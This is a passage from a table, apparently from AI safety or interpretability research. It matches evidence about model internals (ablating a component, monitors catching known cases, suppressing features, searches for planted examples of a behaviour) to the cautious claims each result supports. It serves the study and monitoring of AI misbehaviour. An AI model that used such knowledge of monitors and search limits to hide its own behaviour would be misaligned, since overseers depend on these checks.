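| Ablating A nearly eliminates the behaviour, other abilities remain, and further searches and attempts to elicit the behaviour find no backup | "Disabling A stopped the behaviour in our tests, and we found no other pathway." |
| A monitor on A detects known cases in realistic data that nobody used to build it | "The monitor caught this share of known cases, with this rate of false alarms." |
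| Suppressing a feature increases misbehaviour, and matched controls don't | "This feature contributes to good behaviour in these tests." |
| Suppressing a feature has no effect | "We found no effect from suppressing this feature alone." |
| A search of unknown reliability finds nothing | "This search found no such component." |
| A search that finds most planted examples, including redundant ones, finds nothing | "The behaviour is less likely to be present, though this search misses a known share of cases." |
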